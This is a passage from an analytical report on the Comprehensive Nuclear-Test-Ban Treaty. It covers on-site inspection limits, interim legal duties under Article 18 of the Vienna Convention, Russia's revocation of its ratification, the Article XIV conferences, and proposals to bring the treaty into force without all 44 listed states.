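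Once the Council approves an inspection, the inspectors report on their progress within 25 days, and their work continues unless a majority of the Council votes to end it. They have 60 days, which the Council can extend by up to 70 more days. The inspected state cannot refuse the inspection, but it may protect secrets unrelated to it.

The inspectors may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. The search area in the Namibia exercise was about 900 square kilometres, according to Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026). The Commission shipped about 150 tonnes of equipment there, Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reported. The participants, who included Russian experts, also rehearsed the role of the state requesting the inspection.

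At Lop Nur, even choosing the search area would have been difficult. Floyd's published coordinates for the two events are nearly 60 kilometres apart, too far for a single inspection area to contain both. Much of that distance may be due to the difficulty of locating such weak signals, and NORSAR also warned that it could not determine the position precisely.

Time would also have been a problem, because inspectors look for argon-37, a radioactive gas that forms when neutrons from a nuclear explosion strike calcium in the surrounding rock. Half of it decays every 35 days. By the time DiNanno made his accusation in public, more than five and a half years after the event, practically none would have remained. Drilling could still have recovered longer-lived traces of an explosion, but the inspectors would have needed a good idea of where to drill, and the Council would have had to approve the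 drilling in a separate majority vote.

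## What binds states while the treaty is not in force

A state that tested a nuclear weapon today would not violate Article I of the CTBT, because Article I does not bind anyone yet. The test might still be unlawful for another reason, depending on which state carried it out, and for some nuclear-armed states this is disputed.

### The duty not to defeat the treaty

The strongest candidate is Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work. It covers the period before a treaty enters into force, when a state must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". Carlson quotes the article, which sets different limits on the duty for two groups of states:

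- A state that has signed but not ratified has the duty until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.
- A state that has ratified has the duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that this "is not unduly delayed".

A signatory can end its duty by announcing that it will not join the treaty, while a ratifier has to show that the treaty has taken too long to enter into force.

Article 18 forbids only acts that would defeat the treaty. A nuclear explosion is the clearest example, and Carlson thinks that helping another state to test would also count. Article 18 does not require states to carry out the treaty, so it gives nobody a right to inspect a suspicious site.

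The Vienna Convention had 116 parties in 2019. Six nuclear-armed states have signed the CTBT, and three of them (France, Israel and the United States) have not joined the convention. Many lawyers regard Article 18 as customary law, which applies even to states that have not joined the treaty, so they think it binds these three anyway. The US State Department accepts that "many" of the convention's provisions are customary but does not specify which.

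The table shows how Article 18 applies to each nuclear-armed state and whether that state belongs to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which is in force but allows underground tests.

| State | Duty under Article 18? | What would end it | In the 1963 treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes, as a ratifier | Undue delay | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes, as a ratifier | Undue delay | Yes |
| China | Yes, as a signatory | A clear statement that it will not join | No |
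| Israel | Yes, as a signatory | A clear statement that it will not join | Yes |
| Russia | Yes, as a signatory since revoking its ratification | A clear statement that it will not join | Yes |
| United States | Probably, as a signatory, but some Americans dispute it | A clear statement that it will not join | Yes |
| India, Pakistan | No | Not applicable | Yes |
| North Korea | No | Not applicable | No |

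### Whether thirty years is an undue delay

The Vienna Convention does not define undue delay. Carlson argues that the passage of time alone is not enough, though thirty years seems undue for a treaty that could have entered into force after two. He instead asks whether the delay is frustrating the treaty's purpose or has made the treaty less relevant. He found neither in 2019, when nearly all states had stopped testing, the monitoring network was running, and the ratifying states still met regularly to press for the missing ratifications.

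Under this test, the better the provisional arrangements work, the longer the treaty can wait without the delay becoming undue. If a major power resumed testing, however, the delay would start to frustrate the treaty's purpose. Ratifiers would then have a better case for leaving, so the duty would be weakest when other governments most needed it.

Carlson also suggests that renouncing the treaty would break the members' commitment to the monitoring network. This is a weak argument that members cannot test, because the Preparatory Commission's founding text commits them to preparatory work, not to a test ban.

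The argument over delay has limited practical importance, because only states that have ratified the treaty can cite delay to claim they are no longer bound. Of these, only France and the United Kingdom have nuclear weapons, and the NPT would still forbid nearly all the others to test.

The American duty depends on whether the United States has made clear that it will not join. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration said it would not ask the Senate to approve the treaty but promised to keep supporting the Preparatory Commission and the monitoring network. The Biden administration formally reversed the policy, though Chernenko notes that nothing changed in practice. A decision not to ratify for now is not clearly a decision never to join, so the duty has probably survived.

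### The 2016 statement and resolution 2310

Article 18 does not specify which acts would defeat a particular treaty's object and purpose, but on 15 September 2016 the five recognized nuclear-weapon states jointly declared that a nuclear explosion "would defeat the object and purpose of the CTBT". Together they held more than 95 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons, so their reading of the treaty matters. They also reaffirmed their national moratoria on testing, but stressed that these "do not have the same permanent legally binding effect" as the treaty would have in force.

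Later that month the UN Security Council adopted resolution 2310, its first on the CTBT. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by non-governmental organizations, summarizes the resolution. The Council reaffirmed the norm against testing, recognized the five powers' statement, called on the eight Annex 2 states that had not ratified the treaty to do so, and urged all states to support the organization in Vienna. Forty-two states, including Israel, co-sponsored the resolution. In resolution 1887 of 2009, the Council had already called on all states to refrain from testing.

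Resolution 2310 calls on and urges states rather than ordering them, so it probably did not add a new duty. It is still useful evidence of how the five powers understood the treaty in 2016. The Security Council can issue binding orders under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, but Carlson treats a general ban of that kind as one it has not yet adopted.

The Council has gone further with North Korea, imposing sanctions, demanding that it stop testing, and calling its tests a threat to international peace and security. North Korea has not signed the CTBT and has no duty under Article 18, yet it has less legal freedom to test than India or Pakistan. It may also still have duties under the NPT, because it remains unsettled whether its withdrawal was valid.

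### The objection from the US Senate

The Senate rejected the CTBT in 1999, and some Republicans thought President Obama was trying to give the treaty legal effect without the Senate's approval. On 7 September 2016 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on his plan for a Security Council resolution. According to Carlson, a former senior American official told the committee that Article 18 was one reason the Senate had never approved the Vienna Convention. The official said it would be "a diminution of the role and the authority of the Senate" if a president's signature could bind the country before the Senate had voted.

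Carlson adds that the 2016 statement was one administration's policy, which the next might not share. He leaves open whether the Article 18 argument holds for the United States.

The organizations' 2026 statement takes the opposite view, that the five powers' declaration "gives public expression to the existing legal obligation" of every signatory. On this view, Obama did not create the duty, because the United States had been under it since Clinton signed the treaty in 1996.

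That answers the complaint about Obama but not the one about Article 18 itself, because a critic who denies that the article binds the United States will not accept that the obligation being expressed already existed.

A better reply is that the interim duty takes little power from the Senate. The treaty's lasting obligations, including inspections, still need 67 votes. Under Article 18, the United States can end the interim duty without the other signatories' agreement by making clear that it will not join. But this also makes the duty weak, because it lasts only as long as the United States wants to keep the option of joining.

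### Customary law and the moratoria

A rule of customary law exists only when states generally behave in a certain way because they think the law requires it. A customary ban on testing would matter most for India and Pakistan, which have no duty under Article 18.

States' behaviour supports such a rule. The United Kingdom last tested in 1991 and France in 1996, and only North Korea has openly tested this century. Carlson argues that North Korea's tests do not disprove the rule, because the universal condemnation suggests that other governments think a standard exists.

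The evidence that states believe they are already legally bound not to test is much weaker. In 2014, 104 states, including the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, declared that the moratorium "has become a de facto international norm". But they also called the norm fragile without the treaty's lasting legal force, so their declaration is poor evidence that they believe a binding ban already exists.

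The national moratoria do not fill this gap. A state can bind itself through a public declaration if it shows that it intends to be legally bound. In 2016 the five powers suggested they had no such intention when they distinguished their moratoria from a permanent legal commitment. In 2018 the United States reserved the right to resume testing if the safety or effectiveness of its arsenal required it. Carlson classes the moratoria as policy, which a government can change.

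Legal scholars have not settled the matter either. In *Remedying the limitations of the CTBT?*, Evans (2020) reports general agreement that customary law forbids tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. He finds it uncertain whether the ban extends underground, where any new test would almost certainly take place. Among the scholars he cites, James Green finds evidence for a complete ban but admits some doubt, while Masahiko Asada and Daniel Rietiker are more sceptical.

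Even if customary law bans all nuclear tests, the ban might not bind India. A state that openly and consistently objects to a customary rule while it is forming can be exempt from it. India is the obvious candidate for this exemption because it refused to sign the CTBT and tested in 1998. But its diplomats said in 1996 that they still wanted a comprehensive ban, so India objected more clearly to this treaty than to the principle of a ban.

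The International Court of Justice could give an advisory opinion on whether customary law bans all tests. Carlson advises against asking for one unless there is some sign that the answer would be favourable, because a negative answer would be a setback.

### Russia's revocation of its ratification

Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023. According to Chernenko, it wanted the same status as the United States, which had signed but never ratified. Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares* reports that Russian officials said at the time that they would not test unless the United States did.

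Russia gave up little of practical importance. It kept its signature, and therefore its seat in the Preparatory Commission, and it continued to operate its monitoring stations. The main effect was that Russia became the ninth state holding up the treaty's entry into force.

It is hard to find a rule that provides for withdrawing a ratification before the treaty is in force. The CTBT's withdrawal clause, Article IX, applies only to states parties, and the treaty has none until it enters into force. The Vienna Convention's general rules on leaving a treaty also apply only to parties. Article 18 of the Convention sets out when a ratifying state's interim duty ends but does not mention withdrawing the ratification.

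None of these texts forbids revocation. Russia could argue that it may withdraw its consent to a treaty that does not yet bind anyone. Other ratifiers could answer that ratification is meant to be a firm commitment, and that Article 18 gives undue delay as a reason for release, whereas Russia's reason was parity with the United States. Russia's argument seems stronger, since a ratifying state otherwise could not leave until the treaty took effect. The UN's disarmament office and the CTBTO both count Russia among the nine, so they treat the revocation as effective.

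Revocation also changed how Russia can be released from its duty under Article 18. As a ratifier, Russia could have claimed that undue delay in the treaty's entry into force had released it. Now that it is only a signatory, it keeps the duty until it makes clear that it will not join, which is on paper a simpler way out. Russia has done nearly the opposite. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov has repeatedly said that it remains committed to the treaty's cause, and Moscow welcomed Tonga's ratification in 2026 as a step towards entry into force.

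### Trump's statement of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy tests nuclear weapons, not the Department of War, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Listeners disagreed about whether Trump meant explosive tests or missile tests, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle it.

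Whether the order was lawful depends on the kind of test the president meant. The CTBT does not restrict missile tests or subcritical tests, and some American officials said he meant the latter. According to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, the five recognized nuclear-weapon states share the understanding that the treaty bans any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Even a very small explosion, of the kind the United States accuses Russia and China of conducting in secret, would therefore defeat the treaty's purpose.

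Kimball argues that even a real Chinese test would not justify an American one. His argument is mainly about policy, but Article 18 supports it because the article has no exception for a state that tests in response to another state's test. If several powers resumed testing, though, a government could argue that the treaty had no purpose left to defeat.

President Putin responded by warning that Russia would test if the United States did, and officials were told to prepare the Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya in case. Ryabkov said an American test would very probably set off a "domino effect". Floyd used the same phrase when he told Chernenko that if any major nuclear power tested, other states would probably follow, some of them for the first time.

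By September 2026 the White House had not explained what Trump meant. NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, described the underground explosion in Nevada on 30 September as non-nuclear, so it did not settle the question. Kimball said in October that no state was openly violating the treaty, and that a president who wanted to resume testing would face substantial opposition from Congress and the public.

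In mid-November, Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, told Kommersant that Russia was keeping its moratorium but would respond if others tested. He would not rule out a return to testing. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for the first summit of their three countries' leaders. They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, reports no concrete agreement on arms control. The American and Russian moratoria therefore still depend on each government's own policy, and Russia has tied its policy to what the United States does.

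### What a state could lawfully do now

Under the text of Article 18, China, Israel, Russia or the United States could announce that it no longer intended to join the CTBT, then test underground the same day. The article does not require notice or reasons. Other governments might call this bad faith or argue that customary law forbids the test anyway, but they could not point to a settled rule against it.

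Before testing, France and the United Kingdom would have to claim that the treaty's entry into force had been unduly delayed, or revoke their ratifications, as Russia did, and then announce that they would not join. India and Pakistan would not need to announce anything before an underground test, because the only legal barrier for them is a customary rule that remains unsettled.

If the treaty were in force, all nine nuclear-armed states would be parties, because all nine are on the list of 44. None could lawfully test while it remained a party, but any of them could withdraw under Article IX if it decided for itself that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. Carlson notes that the US National Academy of Sciences cited this clause in 2012 as the answer if testing ever became essential for the United States.

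A withdrawing state would have to give six months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, and describe the events that led to its decision. The ban would continue to bind it during those six months, and the other parties could still ask for an inspection.

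## Conferences and proposals to get past the missing ratifications

Article XIV provides for a conference of the states that have already ratified to address the missing ratifications. Fourteen of these conferences had met by the end of 2025. Lawyers and former officials have also proposed ways for willing states to put the treaty into effect without the holdouts, but governments have not adopted any of them.

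### Fourteen conferences

A majority of the ratifying states, now at least 90 of 179, can call an Article XIV conference, which decides by consensus. Carlson notes that in practice, signatories that have not ratified also take part.

The need for consensus is easiest to defend for the boldest decision a conference might attempt, which is to bring the treaty into force before all 44 states have ratified. Every ratifying state would then be bound by the ban and have to accept inspections. A majority could hardly impose that on a government that had ratified on the understanding that all 44 would join. But the conferences have mostly just encouraged states to ratify, and requiring consensus on those appeals tends to produce wording that nobody minds.

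The first conference opened in Vienna on 6 October 1999. A week later the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 (Koplow, *Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg*, 2017). The ratifying states have met every two years since, lately in New York. The table shows which Annex 2 states ratified between conferences, using dates from the Article XIV Conference's *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025).

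| Period | Annex 2 states that ratified | Still missing at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1999 conference | 26 states | 18 |
| 1999–2001 | Turkey, Bangladesh, Russia, Chile, Ukraine | 13 |
| 2001–2003 | Algeria | 12 |
| 2003–2005 | Democratic Republic of the Congo | 11 |
| 2005–2007 | Vietnam | 10 |
| 2007–2009 | Colombia | 9 |
| 2009–2011 | None | 9 |
| 2011–2013 | Indonesia | 8 |
| 2013–2025 | None (Russia revoked its ratification in 2023) | 9 |

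The most recent ratification by an Annex 2 state was Indonesia's, on 6 February 2012. Russia has since revoked its ratification, so as many Annex 2 ratifications are missing now as in 2008.

It is hard to tell whether the conferences brought about any of these ratifications. The best evidence that they did is that South Korea, Bulgaria, Switzerland, Mexico and Romania all ratified between 24 September and 5 October 1999, just before the first conference, presumably so that they could attend with a full say. A fixed date can hurry a government that already means to ratify, but the conferences have had no visible effect on the eight listed states that have never ratified.

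Some states that have not ratified the treaty attend the conferences. The United States sent Secretary of State Hillary Clinton in 2009 and another senior official, Rose Gottemoeller, in 2013. The 2025 draft declaration lists Egypt, Israel and Yemen as signatories meeting alongside the ratifying states. It urges nine countries, including Egypt and Israel, to ratify "without further delay". China, Iran, Russia and the United States are not listed among the participating signatories, though a government could presumably attend without joining the declaration.

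None of the draft's fifteen measures obliges a holdout to do anything. The ratifying states would appoint coordinators, keep a contact list of countries willing to help them, and encourage regional seminars and the yearly International Day against Nuclear Tests. One measure encourages the remaining Annex 2 states to report voluntarily on their practical steps towards ratifying. Under another, the Provisional Technical Secretariat would collect information on what governments have done to promote the treaty, as it did for earlier conferences. CTBTO's *Activities Undertaken by Signatory and Ratifying States Under Measure (K)* (2017), for example, covers June 2015 to May 2017.

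In the same draft, the states concede that the prospect of entry into force "remains unclear". They regret that the Annex 2 states that have not ratified have made no progress for many years, and they find "no tangible progress" since 2023 towards ratification by the nuclear-weapon states that have not ratified. The only new ratification they could welcome was Papua New Guinea's, which does not count towards the 44.

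Koplow credits the conferences with rallying support for the treaty but says they cannot adopt legally binding measures. Carlson believes their mandate may allow more than encouragement, but no conference has tested this view.

### Which states the treaty could start without

In a 2019 paper that Japan's mission in Vienna helped to fund, Carlson examines four ways to bring the treaty's provisions into effect early. Before choosing one, the ratifying states would have to decide which non-ratifying states they could accept leaving out.

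According to Carlson, most people agree that a single country such as North Korea should not be able to block the treaty if its ratification were the last one missing, but they disagree on what to do about it. Ratification by Egypt and Iran would add little, since the NPT already forbids them nuclear weapons. Carlson leaves open whether ratifying states would go ahead without India and Pakistan, but thinks it "highly unlikely" that they would do so without the United States.

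A device meant for one last holdout would therefore have to do much more today, because nine ratifications are missing, including that of the United States. The table shows the four routes, with two versions of provisional application.

| Route | What states would do | Who would be bound | Stations in non-ratifying states |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty | Put the CTBT's terms into effect through a second agreement | States that join it | Need a separate arrangement |
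| Amendment before entry into force | Change the 44-state rule by an agreement outside the treaty's own procedure | States that accept the change | Need a separate arrangement |
| Waiver | Declare that the treaty is in force without all 44 | All ratifying states | Need a separate arrangement |
| Provisional application of the whole treaty | Agree to apply it as law before entry into force | States that accept it | Need a separate arrangement |
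| Provisional application of Article I | Agree to apply only the ban | States that accept it | Continue as now |

Monitoring stations in signatory states that have not ratified are a problem because the Preparatory Commission would soon hand over to an organization to which those states would not belong. In 2019 Carlson counted nine such states that had stations or were due to have them. Papua New Guinea, the Solomon Islands and Sri Lanka have since ratified, and Russia has revoked its ratification, so there are now seven: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Nepal, Russia and the United States.

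Carlson proposes continuing the provisional arrangements for these countries until they ratify. Their stations would keep sending data, and they would pay contributions to the new organization instead of the Commission. This would need their cooperation. The United States, China and Russia would have to contribute data and money to a network run by an organization they did not belong to, after losing the vote they now have in the Commission.

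### A second treaty

States could replace the CTBT with a treaty that has the same contents and an easier entry-into-force rule, but that would invite governments to reopen other parts of the text, such as the voting rule for inspections. Carlson therefore considers Koplow's idea of a short agreement in which states declare that the CTBT has entered into force for them.

Koplow, a law professor at Georgetown University, published a draft of such an agreement in 2017. It takes over the text of the CTBT apart from the 44-state rule. Each government that joins makes two choices:

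1. It can consent to the agreement by signature alone, by a signature that takes effect after a year, or by signature followed by ratification.
2. It can accept the test ban's terms at once, after a year, or only when all 44 listed states have ratified.

The agreement would take effect a year after twenty states had consented to it. The test ban's terms would also start a year after twenty states had accepted them early, and would apply only to those states. Every member would have to ratify the original CTBT as well, so a holdout that joined would bring that treaty one ratification closer to entry into force.

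Koplow borrowed the individual waiver from the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the Latin American agreement that Australia had used as a model in the 1990s. That treaty was in force for about three-quarters of the eligible states within eight years of its signing. Argentina, Brazil and Chile joined in 1994, and Cuba in 2002. Koplow also notes that many states now on the CTBT's list joined the NPT years after it took effect, including Japan in 1976 and Brazil in 1998. He thinks a test ban could grow in the same way.

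He also expects the agreement to restore a kind of bargaining that the 44-state rule makes difficult. For example, the United States could accept the ban once Russia and China had done so, without waiting for North Korea.

One legal objection concerns states that had ratified only the original CTBT, which would lose their assurance that the treaty would bind nobody until all 44 states had joined. Koplow replies that these states would still not be bound themselves and would lose only the power to hold up others, which he does not think the law should protect. General treaty law lets some members of a treaty make a later agreement among themselves, and he sees no reason to treat this case differently.

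In Koplow's scheme, the monitoring network would serve both groups of states. The same institutions would act as the full organization for states under the whole treaty and as the Preparatory Commission for the others. States under the whole treaty would help pay for inspections, while the others would contribute only to the monitoring system and the existing arrangements. Koplow admits that calculating the dues could be difficult but thinks the double structure would be manageable.

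The threshold of twenty is a more serious weakness, because twenty states without nuclear weapons could bring the agreement into force. It would then forbid testing only by countries that the NPT already forbids to test. Koplow notes that negotiators could instead require the five permanent members of the Security Council to join. But that would give a veto back to China, Russia and the United States, which are the reason a second treaty is needed. He says it would be better for the 44 states to ratify the CTBT.

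### How governments changed the law of the sea

States cannot use the CTBT's amendment procedure until the treaty enters into force. They can still try to change a treaty that is not yet in force by making a separate agreement about it, as they did in 1994 with the Convention on the Law of the Sea. Carlson and Koplow both treat the 1994 agreement as the leading precedent.

Part XI of that convention, adopted in 1982, created an international system for mining the deep seabed, whose minerals were to be the "common heritage of mankind". The Reagan administration objected to how the system allocated mining sites, technology and profits, so it refused to sign and urged its allies to stay out too. The convention nevertheless received the sixty ratifications it needed and was due to take effect on 16 November 1994.

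Governments that wanted the industrial countries to join the convention had little time. They could not use its amendment procedures before it entered into force, and most of its provisions would be closed to amendment for ten years after that. The seabed mining provisions had a separate amendment procedure, but negotiators expected it to be slow.

The negotiators wrote a second treaty and called it an implementing agreement, an idea that one account says they "stumbled upon". They avoided the word "amend" because it might have suggested that they were renegotiating the whole convention and that parliaments would have to approve it again. Several legal scholars considered the title a euphemism because the agreement changed the mining rules extensively. It gave the United States more influence over decisions, removed limits on production, softened the duty to transfer mining technology and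 reduced miners' fees.

Diplomats concluded the agreement on 28 July 1994, less than four months before the convention took effect. The agreement had its own entry-into-force rule, which required forty states to join, including seven "pioneer investors" in seabed mining, five of which had to be developed countries. This helped ensure that the new system would have members able to pay for it.

States that had already ratified the convention could join the agreement without ratifying again. Belize and Kenya joined by signature alone, and sixteen other states used a simplified procedure that took effect within a year. Other governments ratified in the usual way. A state that joined the convention later had to accept the agreement as well.

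The United States and other governments applied the agreement provisionally from 16 November 1994, and it entered into force on 28 July 1996. American participation ended after four years because the Senate did not give its consent. The United States remains outside the convention, although much of the agreement was written to persuade it to join.

In 2016 eighteen states belonged to the convention but not to the agreement. In theory they could have demanded the original mining rules, but they have not insisted on them, and everyone works under the revised rules.

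The 1994 agreement shows that governments can rewrite parts of a treaty before it enters into force, but they had two advantages that the CTBT's supporters lack. The convention was going to take effect on a known date with or without them, which gave them a reason to act before then. The agreement also changed rules that the outsiders disliked. Easing the CTBT's entry-into-force rule would not change a state's duties under the treaty, so it would offer little to a US senator who opposes the ban itself. India is a partial exception because it objected to the entry-into-force rule, among many other things.

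Gabriella Venturini, a legal scholar whom Koplow cites, also thought the circumstances of 1994 were unusual. She considered it "highly unlikely" that the CTBT's supporters would undertake anything so complicated.

The 1973 convention on pollution from ships is a smaller precedent. It needed fifteen ratifications from states that together had half the world's merchant tonnage. By 1976 only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had ratified it, and they had less than one per cent of the tonnage. After a series of tanker accidents, governments absorbed the convention into a new protocol in 1978 and gave members more time to meet its rules on chemicals. The combined treaty entered into force in 1983, and here too the change that helped was to members' obligations.

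Russia's parliament was slow to approve START II, a 1993 American-Russian treaty on cutting nuclear arsenals, so in 1997 the two governments signed a protocol extending the deadlines for destroying weapons. Both legislatures then had to vote on the package again. They never completed those votes, and neither the treaty nor the protocol took effect.

### A waiver by the ratifying states

Carlson's third route is the simplest in theory. The ratifying states would announce that they no longer insist on all 44 ratifications and that the treaty is in force among them. He describes this as giving up a right rather than amending the text. States that had not ratified would have no new duties.

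They could do this by a protocol, a short additional treaty. If some ratifying states wanted a particular holdout to join first, they could delay the protocol until that state joined. Or they could adopt a resolution, as the signatories did in 1996 when they created the Preparatory Commission. A large organization has operated under that resolution for thirty years, and Carlson cites at least one legal authority who regards it as a treaty in its own right.

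Carlson argues that the ratifying states are free to read Article XIV differently today, although the negotiators discussed a waiver in 1996 and left it out. The states could hold a separate meeting if the Article XIV conference seemed the wrong place. He thinks "the law will follow the facts" if they all declare the treaty in force, elect the Executive Council and behave as parties.

This is plausible if every ratifying state agrees, which Carlson considers essential. Even states that missed the meeting would have to agree, so one dissenting government could block the plan, just as a holdout now blocks the treaty's entry into force. Some governments might also need new approval from their parliaments, since they would be bound on different terms from the ones their parliaments had accepted.

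France and the United Kingdom would have the strongest reasons to oppose a waiver. They would be the only nuclear-armed states in the treaty, legally barred from testing and open to inspection, while the United States, Russia and China would not be. The United Kingdom refused a waiver in 1996 for a related reason, and any waiver now would need its consent.

### Applying the treaty provisionally

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets states apply all or part of a treaty as law before it enters into force if the treaty provides for this or "the negotiating States have in some other manner so agreed". The CTBT does not provide for it, so its supporters would need such an agreement.

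The GATT is the best-known precedent for provisional application. Carlson adds that the United States and Russia applied provisions of New START, their later treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, before it was fully in force. Supporters of the test ban have discussed the idea for years. Rebecca Johnson asked in the title of a 2006 article whether it was time to consider provisional application, and Anguel Anastassov drafted an optional protocol for part of the treaty in 2008.

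It is less clear who counts as a negotiating state. Carlson thinks the term covers the states that took part when the UN General Assembly adopted the CTBT. On that reading, an Article XIV conference would be too small a group to decide, but a new General Assembly resolution could. A majority vote may not amount to agreement among the negotiating states, especially since India voted against the treaty in 1996, but this objection would have less force if the resolution bound only governments that volunteered.

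Provisional application of the whole treaty would require a working Conference of the States Parties and Executive Council, since inspections depend on them. It would raise the same questions as a waiver would about stations, dues, and France and Britain. Carlson concludes that it too would need consensus among the ratifying states to be politically workable.

Applying Article I alone would be much simpler. Willing states would accept a binding duty not to test or help others test, with no new institutions and no effect on the monitoring network. They would no longer have to rely on the disputed duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Carlson hoped a growing group of such states would pressure the holdouts and strengthen the case for a ban under customary international law. He thought supporters could launch the initiative within three to six months, in time for the 2019 conference.

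They have not done so, and the 2025 draft does not mention the idea. The idea has also lost value. In 2019 Carlson wanted the three nuclear-armed ratifiers, France, Russia and the United Kingdom, to take part, but Russia has since revoked its ratification. The remaining ratifiers could still make the commitment, but nearly all of them have already promised the same thing under the NPT.

States could reach much the same result through unilateral declarations if they made clear they intended to be legally bound. This would avoid the argument about negotiating states. Carlson recommends coordinating the declarations because a single one would attract little attention. He also warns that a campaign with few participants could make support for the treaty look weak.

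The Security Council could in principle go further and ban testing by every country, including India and Pakistan. But three of the five states with a veto have no CTBT ratification in effect. Carlson doubts that the Council could order states to sign and ratify the treaty.

### Why governments have not used any of these routes

In 2002, Masahiko Asada published an article on the legal questions raised by the treaty's failure to enter into force. Fukui published another in 2017 under almost the same title, with "Revisited" added. The list of legal options has changed more than the political difficulties have.

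The main fear is that an early start would divide the treaty's signatories, who now share one Commission and the same data, into members and non-members of the new organization. Carlson repeatedly warns against creating two mechanisms in place of one, and says that any measure should have consensus or be voluntary. Some states have already indicated that they disagree with provisional application. Carlson suggests explaining to them that applying the ban alone would not affect anyone else, but they may be resisting more out of concern for the existing arrangement than from misunderstanding.

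The position of the United States makes this fear more serious. Carlson finds it hard to imagine the treaty working without the United States, because the country is important to the ban and helps fund the monitoring system. American support for the Commission has opponents at home. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in 2017 to restrict the Commission's funding, according to reporting that Koplow cites. If the treaty started without the United States, critics could ask why American taxpayers should support an organization in which their government had no vote.

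Supporters also disagree on how an early start would affect the holdouts. Carlson thinks a growing group of bound states could put pressure on them. Koplow quotes the opposite fear, that provisional application would create a "screen behind which nonparties could hide". The precedents are inconclusive. Latin America's holdouts eventually joined the regional treaty, though Argentina, Brazil and Chile took 27 years. The United States has stayed out of the law-of-the-sea convention even after other governments changed it to meet American objections.

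The immediate benefits would also be modest. An early start would allow inspections in the ratifying states but not at the Chinese, Russian or American test sites, and it would risk losing the cooperation of those three countries, which now send data to Vienna.

### Joint ratification by China, Russia and the United States

In 2026 Floyd suggested that China, Russia and the United States ratify together, which would not require reinterpreting Article XIV. The three governments could complete their domestic approvals and deposit their ratification documents with the UN Secretary-General on the same day.

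Joint ratification would address the reasons two of the three states have for staying out. Russia revoked its ratification to match the American position, and Carlson expects American ratification to prompt China to follow. If all three acted at once, none would have to make the first concession. The 44-state rule already removes most of the legal risk of going first, so joint ratification would mainly help with prestige and bargaining, which seem to matter a lot to these governments.

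Simultaneous ratification would do less to persuade the American Senate, where the treaty fell 19 votes short in 1999. Some senators might find the treaty more attractive if China and Russia were joining at the same time, but others object to the ban or doubt that anyone can verify it.

Even if they all ratified, the treaty would still need ratification by Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Supporters could then return to a waiver without considering a treaty that left out the United States. But a waiver needs consensus among the ratifying states, which would by then include China, and in 1996 China would not accept a treaty that could enter into force without India.

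## Whether the rule caused the deadlock

Article XIV keeps the treaty out of force until all 44 listed states have ratified it. People who have worked on the treaty disagree about how different things would be if the negotiators had chosen another rule, and they give four main answers.

Johnson blames the rule, writing in her UNIDIR history that it "consigned the treaty to legal limbo". She argues that a treaty that can take effect easily can gain members, and that outsiders come under growing pressure as its norms become part of the law and of what governments expect. A list of states that must ratify gives those outsiders a veto instead. She thinks the NPT would probably never have taken effect if it had required ratification by every state with nuclear capabilities in 1968.

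Others blame the holdout states, arguing that they would have stayed out under any rule for their own reasons. Although Carlson complains about Article XIV, he attributes the delay "mainly" to the failure of key states to ratify and calls the rule "another major factor". The UN also directs its appeals at the states. On 31 August 2026 it warned that refusing to ratify could raise the risk of a new arms race, The Korea Times reported.

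British ministers and diplomats argued in 1996 that a ban without the nuclear powers and the threshold states would not achieve its purpose. If they were right, the strict rule has done little harm, because a treaty that entered into force without those states would have had little value.

The fourth answer is that the provisional system removed the pressure to ratify. Ichimasa (2008), in *Early Entry into Force of CTBT for Future NPT Regime*, argued that any signatory could use the data centre's products around the clock "without any condition", and that governments would eventually lose momentum to bring the treaty into force.

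### What other rules would have produced

A rough test is to apply the rules that the negotiators rejected to the actual ratification dates. The table takes those dates from the Dutch government's treaty database and applies Article XIV's 180-day wait to every rule.

| Rule | Proposed by | When ratifications met it | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 30 states | Japan | 19 March 1999 | 15 September 1999 |
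| Any 60 states | Australia, Indonesia | 12 July 2000 | 8 January 2001 |
| Any 65 states | India, in August 1996 | 20 September 2000 | 19 March 2001 |
| 75 states after five years | Ramaker, in June 1996 | 14 March 2001 | 23 March 2002, unless a ratifier asked for a conference |
| 40 states, including the five recognized nuclear-weapon states | Sweden | Never (at most three of the five) | None |
| Waiver conference once those five have ratified | United States | Never (at most three of the five) | None |
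| 95 per cent of a list (42 of the 44) | United States | Never (at most 36) | None |
| The five plus India, Israel and Pakistan | Britain, informally | Never (at most three of the eight) | None |
| All 44 listed states | Adopted | Never (at most 36) | None |

The treaty would have entered into force by about 2002 under every rule that counted ratifications from any state. It would still not be in force under any rule that required all five recognized nuclear-weapon states to ratify, because China and the United States have not done so. The 95 per cent rule did not require any particular state to ratify, but it would also have failed, because it allowed only two listed states to remain outside the treaty and there have always been at least eight.

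This undercuts part of Carlson's case. He writes that, without a waiver like the one the United States proposed, the list has mainly delayed the treaty. By his own account, though, the American waiver was available only after all five had ratified, so the conference could never have met. Australia's February 1996 version, which dropped that condition, might have worked.

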